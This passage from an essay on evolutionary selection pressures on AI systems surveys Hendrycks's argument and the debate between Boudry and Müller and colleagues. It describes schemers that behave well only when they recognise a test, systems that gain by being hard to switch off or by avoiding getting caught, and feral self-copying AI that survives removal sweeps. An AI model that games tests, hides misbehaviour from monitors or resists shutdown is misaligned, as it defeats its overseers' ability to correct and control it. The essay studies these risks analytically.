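If the two motives always produce the same behaviour, the second fraction is 1 and selection doesn't change the odds. If kludges were nine times as easy to arrive at as schemers, they are still nine times as likely at the end. But the match has to be very close, because if one motive gains 1 per cent on the other at each of 1,000 updates, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of about 21,000. A kludge that misses a few chances of reward could end up far less likely than a motive that makes the model look for all of them. Gradient descent doesn't multiply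 patterns this neatly, so the figure only illustrates how small advantages can compound.

The model's most serious omission, according to the post, is the possibility that a system may revise its motives by reflecting on them. The author thinks such reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations. Motives may also change during deployment, much as culture changes people's, once systems have better memory and more contact with one another.

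A developer could look for these motives in the same way as for evolved drives, by changing the situation. A fitness-seeker should be more attracted than a kludge to a completely unfamiliar way of raising the reward. Schemers are harder to detect, because a schemer that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it. Even the self-copying programs in Avida, which had no motives, evolved to slow down only while the filter was measuring them.

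### Hendrycks on competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, because evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. This argument about deployed systems does not depend on any claim about what happens inside a network.

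For the second premise, Hendrycks relies on three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. He expects many AI agents with different goals and abilities, because armies, companies and private users want different things. Later systems can resemble earlier ones without reproduction, because developers adapt earlier versions and reuse designs, data and training environments even when they train a network from scratch. Some systems will attract more users and imitators than others, as Chrome did when it displaced Internet Explorer.

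He then asks which traits would spread. If one system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be disruptive, the company is more likely to keep the entangled one. If one company tells its system not to break the law and a rival tells its own not to get caught, the rival's system has more options, so it will sometimes do better.

Hendrycks does not think cooperation would protect people. Creatures return favours as long as each has something to offer, and highly capable AI systems may gain little from humans. Selection for helping relatives would lead AI systems to help one another, and selection between groups could set groups of AI systems against groups of people.

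The weak point is the word "selfish". Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at others' expense, with or without intent. This makes the first premise nearly true by definition, since selection favours whatever spreads. But a perfectly obedient assistant that everyone copies would also spread its information very successfully, and Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness in this sense doesn't always involve seeking power or preserving oneself. To conclude that systems that spread well are dangerous, he needs the further claim that ruthless systems get copied more than scrupulous ones.

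Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that Hendrycks offered a string of verbal arguments where a model was needed. Even a tiny model helps with the law-breaking example. Suppose companies copy whichever system earns them more. A system that breaks rules earns an extra $g$ per month, but with probability $p$ someone catches it that month, which costs the company $L$. It spreads only if

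$$g > pL$$

If a rule-breaker earns an extra 10 per month and loses 500 each time it is caught, it spreads when it is caught less often than once in 50 months. Otherwise the scrupulous system spreads. Whether competition favours ruthlessness therefore depends on how well people detect it and who pays for the damage. If the harm falls on strangers who cannot recover their losses, the rule-breaker's own loss $L$ is small and Hendrycks is probably right.

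### Breeders, designers and tangled lineages

The most obvious objection is that people choose which systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they describe evolution as more or less Darwinian depending on factors such as how faithful the copying is and how far success depends on an individual's own features. The process becomes less Darwinian the more people direct it with foresight. They compare AI development to domestication, where fierce competition to be bred can produce docile animals.

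Hendrycks argues that people who appear to be in control of AI development often have little choice, because a company that selects against a profitable trait loses to one that doesn't. On his view, nearly all commercial AI development already counts as natural selection.

Domestication is reassuring only about harmful traits that someone measures where the harm occurs, so what the selectors can see matters more than whether we call the process natural or artificial. The laying hens that pecked their cage-mates to death were domesticated, but their breeders had judged each bird only by its own eggs. Buyers who judge an AI system by its results could make the same mistake, and Hendrycks warns that systems may spread because they appear useful, even if they aren't.

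Another objection is that engineers design much of the variation. Boudry and Friederich note that AI systems may change in large planned leaps, while Darwinian evolution mostly takes small steps. Designed variation can overcome selection, but again only for traits the designers notice. Price's equation adds the two effects together. Suppose that users prefer flattering systems, and that their choices raise the average tendency to flatter by 0.05 between one release and the next. If engineers lower the average by 0.08 when they retrain, it falls by 0.03 overall. If they detect only some of the flattery and lower the average by 0.02, it still rises by 0.03.

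Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers borrow freely from one another and lines of descent become tangled. This seems too strong, because in Willis and colleagues' simulation, users copied the set-ups of unrelated users who earned more, and selfish set-ups still came to dominate the large groups. Borrowing does make it harder for a trait to spread by helping its own lineage at the expense of others, since the others can adopt it too.

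Selection is also weaker when there are fewer lineages. Suppose ten companies each maintain one line of models, and one line acquires a trait that brings it 10 per cent more successors. The formula used earlier for chance and selection gives the trait about a 21 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 10 per cent if it were useless, so luck would decide most outcomes. Among 1,000 independently copied agents, the figures would be 18 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Selection is thus likely to be weak among the underlying models of a few large companies and stronger among the many instructions, tools and adapted versions that people build on them. Hendrycks accepts that few agents, slow adaptation and little competition would make selection weak, but he doesn't expect any of these conditions.

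### The 2026 dispute over how close the danger is

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) updates the argument. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra is an ecosystem in this sense, though a confined one.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry welcomes the distinction but disagrees about where current systems fall. They differ over the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has a language model write a changed version that can itself become a parent. The machine therefore has variation and inheritance, and Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the agents succeed or fail on coding tests that people chose. In the terms used for simulated worlds, the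 machine has a fitness function, so it does not select for survival alone.

They also disagree about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. According to Boudry's account, Müller and colleagues argue that a company may select for docility while later users select for engagement, evasion of filters or skill at attacking others. Boudry answers that selection by many users is still breeding, and that different breeders select for different traits, as they did with dogs. He concedes that some will breed for harmful purposes, but traces that harm to human intentions. That is a fair point about the cause, but it is less reassuring for the people who would be harmed.

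Müller and colleagues also object that farm animals were bred for milk or fur, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that lets humans keep control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves on a board, so they are weak evidence about agents that can run software or spend money.

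Both sides agree that systems copying themselves without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry calls this going feral and thinks it will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice. Efforts to remove such systems would favour the ones that were hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If a sweep deletes 99 per cent of copies and the survivors double seven times before the next sweep, there will be more copies than before ($0.01 \times 2^7 = 1.28$ times the original number). Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, but that humans exterminated several large animals, which were much less intelligent than humans. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help humans avoid the same fate.

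Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. The principle supports banning self-replicating agents, which Boudry also favours, but it doesn't show how near the danger is.

### What deployed systems already satisfy

| Condition | Does it hold for deployed systems? | What remains in doubt |
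|---|---|---|
| Variation | Yes. Hendrycks and his critics agree that many different systems exist | How much of it engineers design |
| Inheritance | Yes. New systems reuse earlier designs, data and code | Whether a given trait survives retraining |
| Differential copying | Yes. People adopt and imitate some systems more than others | Whether harmful traits bring more copies |
| Copying outside human control | Not generally, in Boudry's 2026 assessment | How soon it could begin, and how well people could contain it |

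The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of *Evolvable AI* says that agentic systems may "soon" meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution, which implies that they did not yet meet them. The conditions in the first three rows are enough for some kind of selection, but they don't determine its direction. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed companies towards better-behaved models, which score higher on successive alignment tests. If so, selection among deployed systems currently favours good behaviour, or at least good behaviour on tests.

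Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines both the model and the whole system around it.

Public collections of open-weight models and agent templates would be a practical place to start. For each model, a researcher could record which earlier model it came from, how many later models people derived from it, and how it scores on a trait such as resisting shutdown. These records would show whether models with more of the trait have more descendants, and whether the descendants keep it. Even then, the trait might not be why people copy a model. They might copy it because a famous company released it, for instance, so the researcher should also compare versions that differ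 only in the trait.
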